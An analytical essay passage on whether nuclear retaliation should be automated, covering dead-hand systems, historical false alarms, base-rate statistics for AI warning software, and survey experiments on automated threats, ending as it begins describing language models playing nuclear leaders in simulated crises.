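Lin says that the conditions measure different things and that no formula can combine them. He advises considering them together and says that meeting more of them is better. That works for ruling out the worst ideas, but a simple count could mislead. A warning tool might have a commercial equivalent, run separately from other systems and perform well on past launches, yet give officers no independent way to check it during an attack. Those three advantages would not make up for that defect. A tool that informs the launch decision should be used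 only if officers have time to check its result and a separate source to check it against.

Hays sorts uses mainly by how close they are to the launch decision. He rates equipment monitoring and training simulators as low risk, and automatic message routing and help with targeting as medium. His high-risk group includes strikes without human authorisation. It also includes advice that leaders treat as authoritative because they are short of time, so he does not think human approval is enough to make a system safe. He suggests screens that show the president the trade-offs between several courses of action, including diplomatic ones, instead of a yes-or-no choice.

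Testing the software alone would miss much of this. The Federation of American Scientists' risk-assessment memo recommends testing AI together with its operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and having specialists attack the system to see how both the software and the people respond. These tests are worth adding because a model that is right 99% of the time could still make a warning team perform worse if the team stopped checking for the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

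The military has a demanding approval process for nuclear equipment, and it certifies the main missile-warning satellites after checking that they will work as intended even during an attack. But that process suits closed systems that one organisation controls from end to end. The Pentagon is now launching larger networks of cheaper satellites, which may contribute to nuclear warning without being certified, and Hays writes that they are arriving faster than the government can work out how to certify them. He thinks a signal from the certified satellites might be enough to wake the president, and asks how much weight officers should give to data from the new ones. Software that combines the two will have to assign a weight to each, so someone will have to decide those weights before it goes into service.

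## Whether a dead hand would strengthen deterrence

A dead hand is meant to retaliate if the president is killed, which even perfect warning software could not do. It might strengthen deterrence by making retaliation happen where it would otherwise fail. It might also persuade an enemy that the United States would carry out a threat it might otherwise shrink from. Lowther and McGiffin argue mostly that retaliation could fail. They warned, in a passage reproduced by the Washington think tank CNAS (2019), that attack-time compression could put the United States in "an impossible position".

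### Which weapons have to fire quickly

The United States would have much less time to launch some of its nuclear weapons than others. An enemy knows where its land-based missile silos are, so any missiles under attack would have to be launched before the enemy's warheads arrived. Bombers would have to take off, but their crews could turn back, and in Blair's timeline they fire their first weapons 8 to 12 hours after a Russian launch.

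Submarines at sea don't have to launch quickly. Even in Blair's timeline, which assumes that the president fires on warning, they begin launching several minutes after Russian warheads have started to explode. He writes that the submarine force could endure for days, weeks or months. A president who lost every silo would still have it. Attack-time compression therefore threatens the entire ability to retaliate only if the attack also prevents anyone from sending the submarines an order.

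O'Brien examined the new Russian weapons and found little that would do this. The Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long flight, so leaders would have slightly more time, though they would know less about where it would land. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could destroy a port but could never reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, and probably could not get close enough to Washington to threaten leaders there. The Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, might arrive from an unexpected direction but is otherwise about as hard to detect as other cruise missiles.

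A cruise missile fired from a submarine near the coast is a more serious danger to Washington. O'Brien accepts that the capital is vulnerable to one but says it has been for decades, and that Cold War planners responded by spreading leaders among several sites. Blair thought the danger was growing. He wrote that cruise missiles would probably escape detection all the way to the East Coast, and that the first warning could be an explosion that killed the top civilian and military leaders.

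If Blair is right, Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would work badly against the weapon that leaves the least time to respond. The mode acts when sensors detect incoming weapons, so it could not respond to a missile they missed. A system that waited for explosions, as Perimeter did, would work better.

### Whether an order would get through

An attacker who wanted to prevent retaliation would do better to aim at the command system than at the weapons. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, estimates that the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets connected with its missiles, bombers and submarines. The attacker would not have to destroy the whole command system, because delaying a launch order until other warheads reached the silos might be enough.

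Blair believed that a few dozen well-aimed warheads could cripple the system, which would probably collapse within minutes, or hours at most, and would not recover. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, disagrees. He told ChinaTalk that the United States has planned extensively for a decapitation strike and has "redundancy" even in that event.

McGuire gave no details, while Blair gave many. Blair's most vivid examples came from his military service in the 1970s, and he acknowledged that engineers had since fixed some of the faults. Press takes a position between them. He thinks that parts of the American system need modernising, but that the mobile command posts of the most advanced nuclear powers can be very secure. He worries more about other countries.

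Deterrence may not depend on who is right in this dispute. Suppose that an attacker would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as it would gain from an unanswered strike. It should then expect to lose by striking whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1 in 101, or about 1%, so raising that chance from 80% to 99% would not change its decision. Press also points out that a simple retaliatory strike on targets chosen in advance places fairly few demands on a command system, which only has to carry a basic order.

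A leader who believes that nuclear war is coming anyway might think an attack on the American command system worth trying even if it could easily fail, because the alternative would be a strike from an intact American force rather than peace. This is probably the best argument for a dead hand, since killing the American leadership would achieve much less if retaliation followed regardless.

But a dead hand replaces the person who decides, and its orders still have to reach the forces:

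| | Orders can reach the forces | Orders cannot reach the forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone with authority is alive and in contact** | A person can order retaliation | Software would face the same broken links |
| **Nobody with authority is alive and in contact** | A dead hand could order retaliation | A dead hand would need links of its own that survived |

Soviet engineers gave Perimeter its own command rockets so that it could send launch orders if the normal communication links were destroyed. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would not by itself protect the antennas and aircraft that carry such orders. Blair's fears about broken links therefore mainly support building better links, and he asked for a "robust and enduring" command system rather than an automatic one.

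Software could send the launch order within seconds, before communication links failed and while a president was still being briefed. But it would have to act on a warning, before anything had exploded, so it would make retaliation more certain only by increasing the risk of starting a war by mistake.

### How the United States prepared for decapitation

American planners worried about decapitation throughout the Cold War. They responded mainly by putting people who could give or relay a launch order in places that were hard to hit.

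The best known was an aircraft code-named Looking Glass. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, rotated these planes so that one was always flying over the middle of the country with a general on board. Blair, who worked for a time as a support officer for the mission, did not find it reassuring. A vital antenna, a wire three miles long, tended to jam as it unwound from the back of the plane. Scientists had also found that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, a burst of energy that damages electronics, might leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes.

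Engineers have since protected the command aircraft against such pulses. The E-6B, which now does this work, also trails a long wire to send very low frequency signals to submarines. Hays notes that both the E-6B and the larger E-4B still depend on airbases, refuelling and safe airspace. The E-4B normally waits on the ground, and Blair pointed out that a surprise attack could destroy it there. The Air Force has ordered a replacement for the E-4B.

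Planners also automated how launch orders were sent. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a message system that Strategic Air Command introduced in 1968. A person had to start the system, which could not order a launch itself, but it could then transmit the launch message even if an attack destroyed the command centres.

The Air Force's Emergency Rocket Communications System, a rocket relay, worked on the same principle until it was retired in the early 1990s. A crew would have loaded the message only after someone with authority had ordered a launch, and the crews who received the broadcast would have checked the codes and turned their keys as usual.

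Perimeter's rockets also transmitted launch orders, but the bunker crew could launch them without an order once the system's conditions had held for a set time, which Horowitz and colleagues put at between 15 minutes and an hour. The American rockets could get an order through when communication links were broken, but they didn't help if the leaders died before giving one.

By law, if the president dies, the vice president takes over, followed by the Speaker of the House and others on a fixed list. To remove all lawful authority, an attacker would have to kill or isolate everyone on the list. The practical difficulty is finding the right successor quickly and connecting them to the forces. Hays recounts that in the late 1970s Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, ordered surprise evacuations of the White House, which exposed clear weaknesses in the plans.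 As a young launch officer in 1973, Blair thought it unlikely that any lawful successor would survive a Soviet first strike and get an order out.

Predelegation covered that possibility. According to Blair, every president from Dwight Eisenhower to Ronald Reagan gave senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, although John F. Kennedy did so only by leaving Eisenhower's instructions in place. The commanders passed this authority down to some generals and admirals, including the general aboard Looking Glass. It applied if an identified enemy had definitely used nuclear weapons against American or allied territory or forces, and the top leaders were disabled or out of contact. Once those conditions were met, the commanders had almost complete discretion. A former superior of Blair's, who became deputy head of Strategic Air Command under Reagan, told him that he could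 have ordered an all-out nuclear attack.

Blair's account of the 1980s is hard to reconcile with Knight-Boyle's history, in which predelegation shrank from 1968 onwards. Blair relies largely on one retired officer's recollection, so it is uncertain how much authority commanders still had in that decade. The two accounts roughly agree on when predelegation ended. Blair dates the end to about 1993, under Bill Clinton, and says that Clinton's defence secretary, William Perry, confirmed it to him. But the government left the launch codes spread among military commands.

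A general with predelegated authority can retaliate after the country's leaders are killed, as a dead hand would, but can also look for a surviving successor, ask other commands what they have seen, or wait. Blair thought that predelegation reduced the pressure to fire on warning, and Perimeter's builders made a similar claim about their own system. He also thought it was dangerous, because commanders might launch an attack that the president did not want in the confusion of a war, and because so many people held the codes that missile crews could not tell whether an order really came from the president.

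Washington withdrew this predelegated launch authority after the Cold War, presumably because it had come to fear losing control more than decapitation. A president could restore it with a signature, and Blair expected the question to return as relations with Russia worsened. Supporters of a dead hand therefore need to show that software would do better than a surviving general with launch authority, not just better than having no one to order a launch. Speed is a weak argument for software, because the submarines do not have to launch quickly.

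Some popular accounts say the United States had a small dead hand of its own, a "dead man's switch" on early B-52 bombers that would have released or detonated the bombs if the crew had died. The claim is hard to confirm. Even if it is true, the switch could at most have finished an attack that somebody had already ordered, as long as crews armed it only after receiving the order. The National Security Archive describes Head Start, a 1958 operation that kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air continuously for three months. Under a procedure called Positive Control, alert bombers stayed on their holding routes unless they received a coded order to head for Soviet territory, so a crew that lost contact would not have attacked.

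### Why Russia has more reason to automate

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country confident in its second strike has little to gain from automation and would rather avoid the risk of an accident, while a country that fears losing its ability to retaliate may accept that risk. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, a 2026 essay in the Texas National Security Review, likewise concludes that AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on their second-strike capabilities.

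By this reasoning, Russia has more cause for concern than the United States. Press notes that even the Soviet Union, a superpower, had trouble keeping its missile submarines safe from American forces. He adds that almost every major American military operation since 1991 has opened with strikes on radars, communications and leaders. Russian planners would have to expect the same in a war that began without nuclear weapons. Many countries run their nuclear and conventional forces through shared networks, so conventional air strikes could damage an enemy's nuclear command whether or not the Americans intended it.

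McGuire gave ChinaTalk a different explanation, that Russia automated because it does not trust its people to use the weapons, whereas American commanders are highly confident that theirs would obey. Hoffman's report that Soviet officers in exercises phoned headquarters to verify launch orders fits this explanation. But distrust of missile crews explains only why Soviet engineers built missiles that could fire without them, not why anyone would automate the decision to launch, which most witnesses agree the Soviet military left to officers in a bunker.

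The American position could get worse if AI helped enemies find submarines by picking out faint signals in data from satellites and undersea sensors. McGuire is "profoundly worried" about this and thinks the United States can't rely on submarines staying hidden even for the next 5 to 10 years. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official who took part in the same conversation, thinks the danger is not close. But he suggested that even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines could change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

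A dead hand would be a poor remedy if an enemy could find the submarines, because the enemy could sink them before a launch order arrived from either a president or a computer. Software would help only if it ordered a launch at the first sign of an attack, which would put the submarines under the same time pressure as the silos. The United States could instead protect the submarines better or rely more on other forces that are hard to find.

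### Throwing away the steering wheel

An enemy might believe that the United States could retaliate and still doubt that it would. If an attack destroyed a few American bases, and retaliating would lead the enemy to destroy American cities, a president might reasonably hold back. An enemy who expected this might risk the attack.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape the theory of nuclear bargaining, explained how a threat that would be irrational to carry out can still work. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) illustrates his reasoning with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Neither wants a crash, so neither can easily convince the other that they will keep going. But a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window gains an advantage by giving up the ability to swerve, because the other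 driver must then either give way or die.

Schelling's other idea was that a threat can work by creating a risk instead of promising a definite result. If two climbers are roped together, neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, making a fatal slip more likely until the other gives in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

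Governments can make a nuclear threat harder to back out of by issuing it in public, so that backing down would be humiliating, by putting their forces on high alert, or by delegating launch authority to officers who may be less cautious. In each case, somebody still has to choose to launch. Automation might bind a leader more tightly, since a computer would retaliate even when doing so was pointless, unless someone had programmed it not to.

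Automating retaliation strengthens deterrence only if the adversary believes it has been done. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation consists of software, whose effects are hard to demonstrate before a crisis. If a government automated its retaliation but could not prove it had done so, it would give up the choice of whether to retaliate and gain no added deterrence.

In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz discuss whether an enemy would believe a government that said it had automated nuclear launch. A government is unlikely to show an enemy the code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation makes threats more effective, governments also have a reason to claim falsely that they have automated. An enemy might still believe the claim because of spying, or because the government had told the truth about automation before. It might also believe the claim if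 it came from a dictator known to distrust his own army. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a moderate suspicion that launch is automated might be enough to make an enemy consider backing down.

Another difficulty with Lowther and McGiffin's plan is that a president who can switch on automatic mode during a crisis can presumably switch it off again, and an enemy would expect this. The off switch is a sensible protection against error, but it means the plan would firmly bind the president only after the president had died or lost contact.

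### The experiments with British voters and politicians

No country is known to have threatened another with a fully automated launch system, so Schwartz and Horowitz had no historical record to study and ran three survey experiments in Britain instead. They chose Britain because it has its own nuclear weapons and leads the NATO force in Estonia.

In September 2023, the researchers recruited 800 British citizens through Prolific, an online survey company. Participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. He does not mention nuclear weapons. Participants answered questions about this version, then read a second one in which Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO has ignored the warning.

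About half of the participants read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO action, and that "a computer—rather than Putin" would decide. This group also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

Making the nuclear threat explicit increased the share of participants who thought nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO crossed Putin's line, from 35% to 56%. It also reduced support for crossing the line from 54% to 45%.

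Participants who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more opposed to defying him, and 20% were strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% of the other group. But they put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon by mistake more than 13 percentage points higher.

The line about a computer deciding instead of Putin may have exaggerated the difference. In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, without that line or the matching one about Putin. Participants still found the automated threat more believable. They were also somewhat less willing to defy it, but this time the difference was too small to rule out chance. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz say automation raised the public's belief in the threat by over 13 points, a figure that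 probably comes from this larger sample.

The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of parliament. Because there were so few of them, each read all three versions, with the two explicit threats in random order. The wording followed the second public study.

| MPs' answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
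| Reluctance to cross it, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perceived chance of use by mistake | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the one under Putin's control, a difference of about ten people in a group of 117. On the 7-point scale, the difference was 0.18 points, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not find the automated threat significantly more believable or see a significantly greater risk of an accident.

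The steering-wheel theory predicts that people back down because they have become more certain that the threat is real, but the MPs became more willing to back down without becoming more certain. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented AI threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for retreating. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

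The design has other limits. Participants answered questions about an imaginary war, and politicians with real intelligence reports and hours to decide might behave differently. The researchers also told everyone that the automated system was real and switched on, so the study did not test whether a country could prove this to an adversary. They describe the effects as meaningful but modest, and stress that many participants did not change their views.

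### What this implies for an American system

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion. With a dead hand, the United States would be threatening to retaliate for a nuclear attack on itself, which is much more credible. Even scholars who doubt that countries can use nuclear threats to coerce others generally accept that nuclear weapons deter a major nuclear attack on their owner.

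An enemy should hesitate to count on American restraint, as a story from Blair shows. Carter once took part in an exercise that began with a limited Soviet strike, and according to a general who stood next to him, he reacted angrily and ordered a massive counterattack. He might have acted differently in a real war, but a Soviet planner who heard about the exercise would have had little reason to think that American retaliation had to be automated to be credible.

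If enemies already think retaliation very likely, automation can raise their estimate only a little. It could raise the estimate far more in the experiment, because the British participants thought that Putin might well be bluffing. Enemies have better reason to doubt an American threat to use nuclear weapons in defence of an ally. Charles de Gaulle, as president of France, asked whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. Automation might add more to this threat, but a dead hand that acts only when the president is dead or out of contact would not, because the president would normally be alive when an ally came under attack.

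The public results also suggest that making a threat more believable does not always make it work. After the explicit threats in the first study, 45% of participants still supported crossing Putin's line, although more than half of the sample expected nuclear use to follow. People weigh what they would lose by giving in as well as the risk of defiance. A Russian or Chinese leader who believed an American attack was imminent might likewise strike first despite being almost sure of retaliation.

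Fear of an accident also works differently in a defensive system. In Schelling's example, the second climber can end the danger by giving in, but British participants feared that the Russian system might fire by mistake even if NATO obeyed Putin. If Russian leaders had the same fear of an American system, they might try to calm a crisis before the president switched it to automatic mode. They might equally put their own forces on higher alert or look for a way to disable the system. In the first British study, explicit nuclear threats of both kinds made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending.

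In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed countries strengthen their second-strike forces in response to the danger of automated threats. To test Lowther and McGiffin's claim more closely, researchers could ask Russian or Chinese officials about an American system that responded only to nuclear attack, and let the officials judge whether it was real and switched on.

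## Whether a machine could be trusted to recognise an attack

Even a dead hand that retaliated only for a nuclear attack would first have to recognise one. No country has fired nuclear missiles at another, so most evidence about how warning systems perform under stress comes from false alarms. Four of these are known in enough detail to consider what a machine would have done in place of the people on duty.

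### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, an American radar at Thule in Greenland, in service for only five days, picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and the warning system mistook them for missiles. It reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The designers had not thought of the Moon, so that figure could not have allowed for its echoes. Wright adds that some accounts describe a calm reaction and others near panic. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a 1975 study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, records that the system predicted no impact points and that NORAD and Strategic Air Command both treated the alarm as false.

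The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much more convincing. Shortly before 9 a.m., screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and a reserve command post in Maryland showed a huge Soviet strike, as Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without him on board. Officers then checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and found no sign of an attack. The false data ran for three minutes, but NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

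According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers somehow sent its output to the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion.

On 3 June 1980, at about 2.26 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. In the Pentagon's war room, nothing appeared for 12 minutes, then 200 submarine missiles, then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly all landed already. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, reported these figures to President Carter in the Department of Defense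 memo *False Missile Alert* (1980).

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that officers had quickly become suspicious of the false warning because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The cause was a faulty chip worth less than 50 cents. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and looked normal, and nobody there could see what the other posts were receiving. Engineers installed software to catch a repeat, but it missed the fault when it came back three days later, and the bomber crews started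 their engines again.

The best-known alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported one American launch, then several more, up to five. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep out such glare, but near the autumn equinox the Sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose bunker had to validate the warnings, judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) note that the ground radars had also detected nothing.

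Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war on his own. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, a satellite alarm would not have been enough for a launch, whatever Petrov reported.

### What a dead hand would have done

| Alarm | What exposed the error | Perimeter's rules | Software that acts on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | No predicted impact points | No launch | Could launch, unless a rule required impact points |
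| Test data, 1979 | Raw satellite data and radar stations | No launch | Would probably launch if it read NORAD's processed data, but not if it read the sensors |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Silent sensors and inconsistent numbers | No launch | Could launch if it trusted NORAD's messages, but not if it read the sensors |
| Sunlight, 1983 | Only five missiles, and nothing on radar | No launch | Could launch if satellites alone were enough |

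Perimeter would have passed all four tests, because it required nuclear explosions on home soil and a loss of contact with the leadership, and a false missile warning produces no explosions. A false warning could have triggered it only if its explosion sensors had also failed for an unrelated reason and it had lost contact with the leadership. Nobody outside Russia knows how reliable those sensors are.

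Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could respond before anything had exploded, so its performance would depend on where the software got its data. Lin judges that an AI combining all the sensor data would have treated the 1979 alarm as real. This is right if the AI took its data from the contaminated computer, but an AI connected directly to the satellites and radars would have detected no missiles, just as the officers found none when they checked.

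An engineer could also write Petrov's reasoning into the software as a rule to ignore any attack of five missiles or fewer. That rule would have worked in 1983, but it would also make the system ignore a few missiles aimed at Washington, which might be the decapitation strike that a dead hand is meant to deter.

### Why most alarms would be false

Warning systems constantly handle suspicious signals. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between the American command posts from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four cases went to the next level, which brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two of those were the computer faults of November 1979 and June 1980. The other two involved a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and four missiles that Soviet forces had launched in training. None went to the highest level,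 which brings in the president.

None of these events was an attack, and that creates a problem for even a very good detector. The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose a warning system has to judge 100 suspicious events a year, which is close to the American rate at that time, and that a real attack comes once a century. Over the century it will judge 10,000 events, of which 9,999 are harmless. Suppose too that the software recognises 99% of real attacks and wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of harmless events. It will almost certainly catch the attack, but it will also produce about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

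(0.99 × 1) ÷ (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 1%.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The detector is right about 99% of the events it judges, yet 99% of its alarms are false, because there are so many more harmless events than attacks. Making the detector more accurate helps, but it has to become extraordinarily accurate before an alarm means much:

| False alarms among harmless events | False alarms in a century | Chance that an alarm is real |
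|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

A person who receives a doubtful alarm can look for more evidence, but software that launched on every alarm would be expected to start a nuclear war about once a year, based on the first line of the table.

Lowther and McGiffin could answer that a president would switch on automatic mode only in a crisis, when an attack is much more likely. That would make any alarm more likely to be real. But suppose a crisis lasts ten days and carries a 1 in 100 chance of a real attack. At the same rate of suspicious events, about three would occur in that time, so the chance of a false alarm would be about 3%, compared with 1% for a real one. Roughly three alarms in four would still be false. Suspicious events might also be more frequent than usual, since both sides would be moving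 their forces.

### Three algorithms and one bad input

The 2024 proposal's main protection against mistakes is that several algorithms must agree before the system acts. In theory, if three algorithms each raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless events and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong together in one in a million such events (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). At 100 harmless events a year, that is one mistaken launch every 10,000 years on average.

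But the algorithms might all receive the same bad data. Suppose this misleads all three in one event out of a thousand. The total rate of unanimous false alarms is then about 0.001 + 0.000001, or 0.001001, almost all of it from the bad data. The system would launch by mistake about once in ten years. If each algorithm became ten times more accurate, the rate at which all three err independently would fall to one in a billion, but the total would stay at about one in a thousand. A fourth algorithm reading the same data would not help either.

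The one in a thousand is also only an illustration, but the American record doesn't suggest it is pessimistic. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. Most of these faults would probably not have fooled three algorithms, but the 1979 test data might well have, because it showed a complete and coherent attack on every screen. That is one such failure in a period with 147 possible threats, though one case is too few for a reliable rate.

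In 1985, GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that NORAD had addressed the causes of earlier false events but that such events continued.

Depp and Scharre, who want the United States to reject a dead hand outright, ask whether any use of AI in nuclear operations should require two independent systems, built differently and trained on different data. Two such systems would protect against the peculiarities of a single model and be harder for an enemy to fool with one trick. They would not have helped in 1979 if both had read the contaminated display.

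### Confirmation by satellite and radar

The United States now requires both satellites and radars to confirm an attack. This guards against shared faults better than voting algorithms do, because the two systems use separate inputs. Sunlit clouds can trigger a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but they do not produce radar returns like those of warheads. In 1960 the United States had no warning satellites in service, so it had no comparable way to check the Thule radar.

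Satellites can also help show that a radar warning is false. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket whose path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile sent to blind their radars with a high-altitude explosion. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase. Forden argues that Russia's satellites, which were watching the American missile fields, must have shown him that no mass launch was following.

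Independent sensors help only if someone compares their data. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command received submarine-warning data directly from the satellites and coastal radars as well as NORAD's analysis, but its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After the false alarm, new instructions required the officer to compare the two sources first under most conditions. A computer could do this faster than a person, and perhaps more reliably.

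Agreement between satellite and radar shows only that a missile exists. In the Soviet training launch of March 1980, the missiles were real, and one seemed to have an unusual range of possible targets. Two accurate sensors could have confirmed that launch without showing that it was for training.

A dead hand that followed this rule and always waited for radar confirmation would lose much of the speed for which Lowther and McGiffin want it. It would also need instructions for what to do if a radar stopped sending data. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack. If the software treated a missing radar signal as a reason not to launch, an enemy could disable it by hitting the radars first, but if it treated the missing signal as evidence of an attack, a power cut could count as confirmation. A president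 would face the same ambiguity, but could call the radar station or wait to see whether any warheads detonated.

### What machine learning changes

There has never been a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a model on records of missile tests and on simulations. Such a model would probably have classified the false data in the 1979 alarm as an attack with high confidence, because those data came from a simulation similar to the ones used in training. It might have had less confidence in classifying a real attack, which would differ from the simulations in ways nobody could predict.

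Lin points out that machine learning finds statistical patterns but cannot by itself establish what caused them. A model might learn that certain flashes usually mean a launch without representing anything about engines or clouds. He also thinks AI is no better than people at handling situations nobody has foreseen, and that people can at least sometimes guess. The false alarms caused by the Moon in 1960 and by sunlight in 1983 were situations of this kind. In 1983, Petrov did not know what was causing the signal, but he could still doubt that it meant war.

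Even the label on a correct detection can mislead. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that detects a missile being fuelled. The label "fueling" may prompt an analyst to look for more information, but "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion about intentions that the data may not support. In an automatic system, that label could pass to the next program without an analyst seeing it.

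An enemy could also try to deceive the system. As early as 1975, Wainstein and colleagues wrote that an enemy could spoof, black out or attack the northern warning radars, though they added that such interference might serve as a warning and make surprise harder. A trained model adds another vulnerability, because someone who had stolen a copy could test signals on it in private until they found one that it misclassified.

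A third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight might fake an attack by one to provoke retaliation from the other. An intruder would more likely try to make a real attack look harmless, and the unanimity rule would make that easier, because misleading just one algorithm could stop the automatic response.

Repeated false alarms could do similar damage. Brown told Carter in 1980 that he was determined to keep them from making people ignore a real alarm. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. An intruder who set off a few harmless alarms might persuade a president to leave automatic mode off, and would then not need to defeat it.

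### The case for the machine

People did not perform perfectly in these incidents either. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. Podvig rates the human response less highly. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), he reconstructs the incident, which lasted 33 minutes, and finds that by 2.28 a.m., about three minutes after the first false display, NORAD had reported that it had no detections. Yet at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert level, and as a result a command aircraft took off in the Pacific.

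The officers had direct satellite and radar data showing that nothing was happening, but they still took a screen of random numbers seriously. Podvig thinks they followed their checklists, which did not include the option of saying the display made no sense. On 6 June, when everyone had reason to distrust the equipment, Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again and ended its alert 13 minutes after the other command posts had finished their conference. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

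Software that compared NORAD's messages with the sensor data could have rejected both June alarms in seconds. Depp and Scharre think that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, and Lin accepts that it could help people resolve conflicting signals more quickly. AI could also learn from experience in a way that successive duty officers may not. According to Forden and colleagues, Russia had by 2000 collected more than 15 years of data on natural events that resemble launches. A program can learn to recognise clouds and falling rockets from the many examples available, so the scarcity of real attacks matters less for this task.

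Machines can kill by mistake even when people are involved. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were in the loop both times, but Depp and Scharre write that the operators did not fully understand the highly automated system they were supposed to control.

Nobody has ever launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, which shows that people can reject bad warnings. It doesn't show that they would recognise a real attack in time, which is Lowther and McGiffin's main worry. A device that always reported "no attack" would have the same record. Human scepticism also depends on politics. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers doubted the 1979 warning from the start partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. They might have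 believed it during a crisis.

This makes a reasonable case for software that helps officers reject false alarms, but a much weaker one for software that launches nuclear weapons.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other research has studied how AI behaves when it has to decide. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

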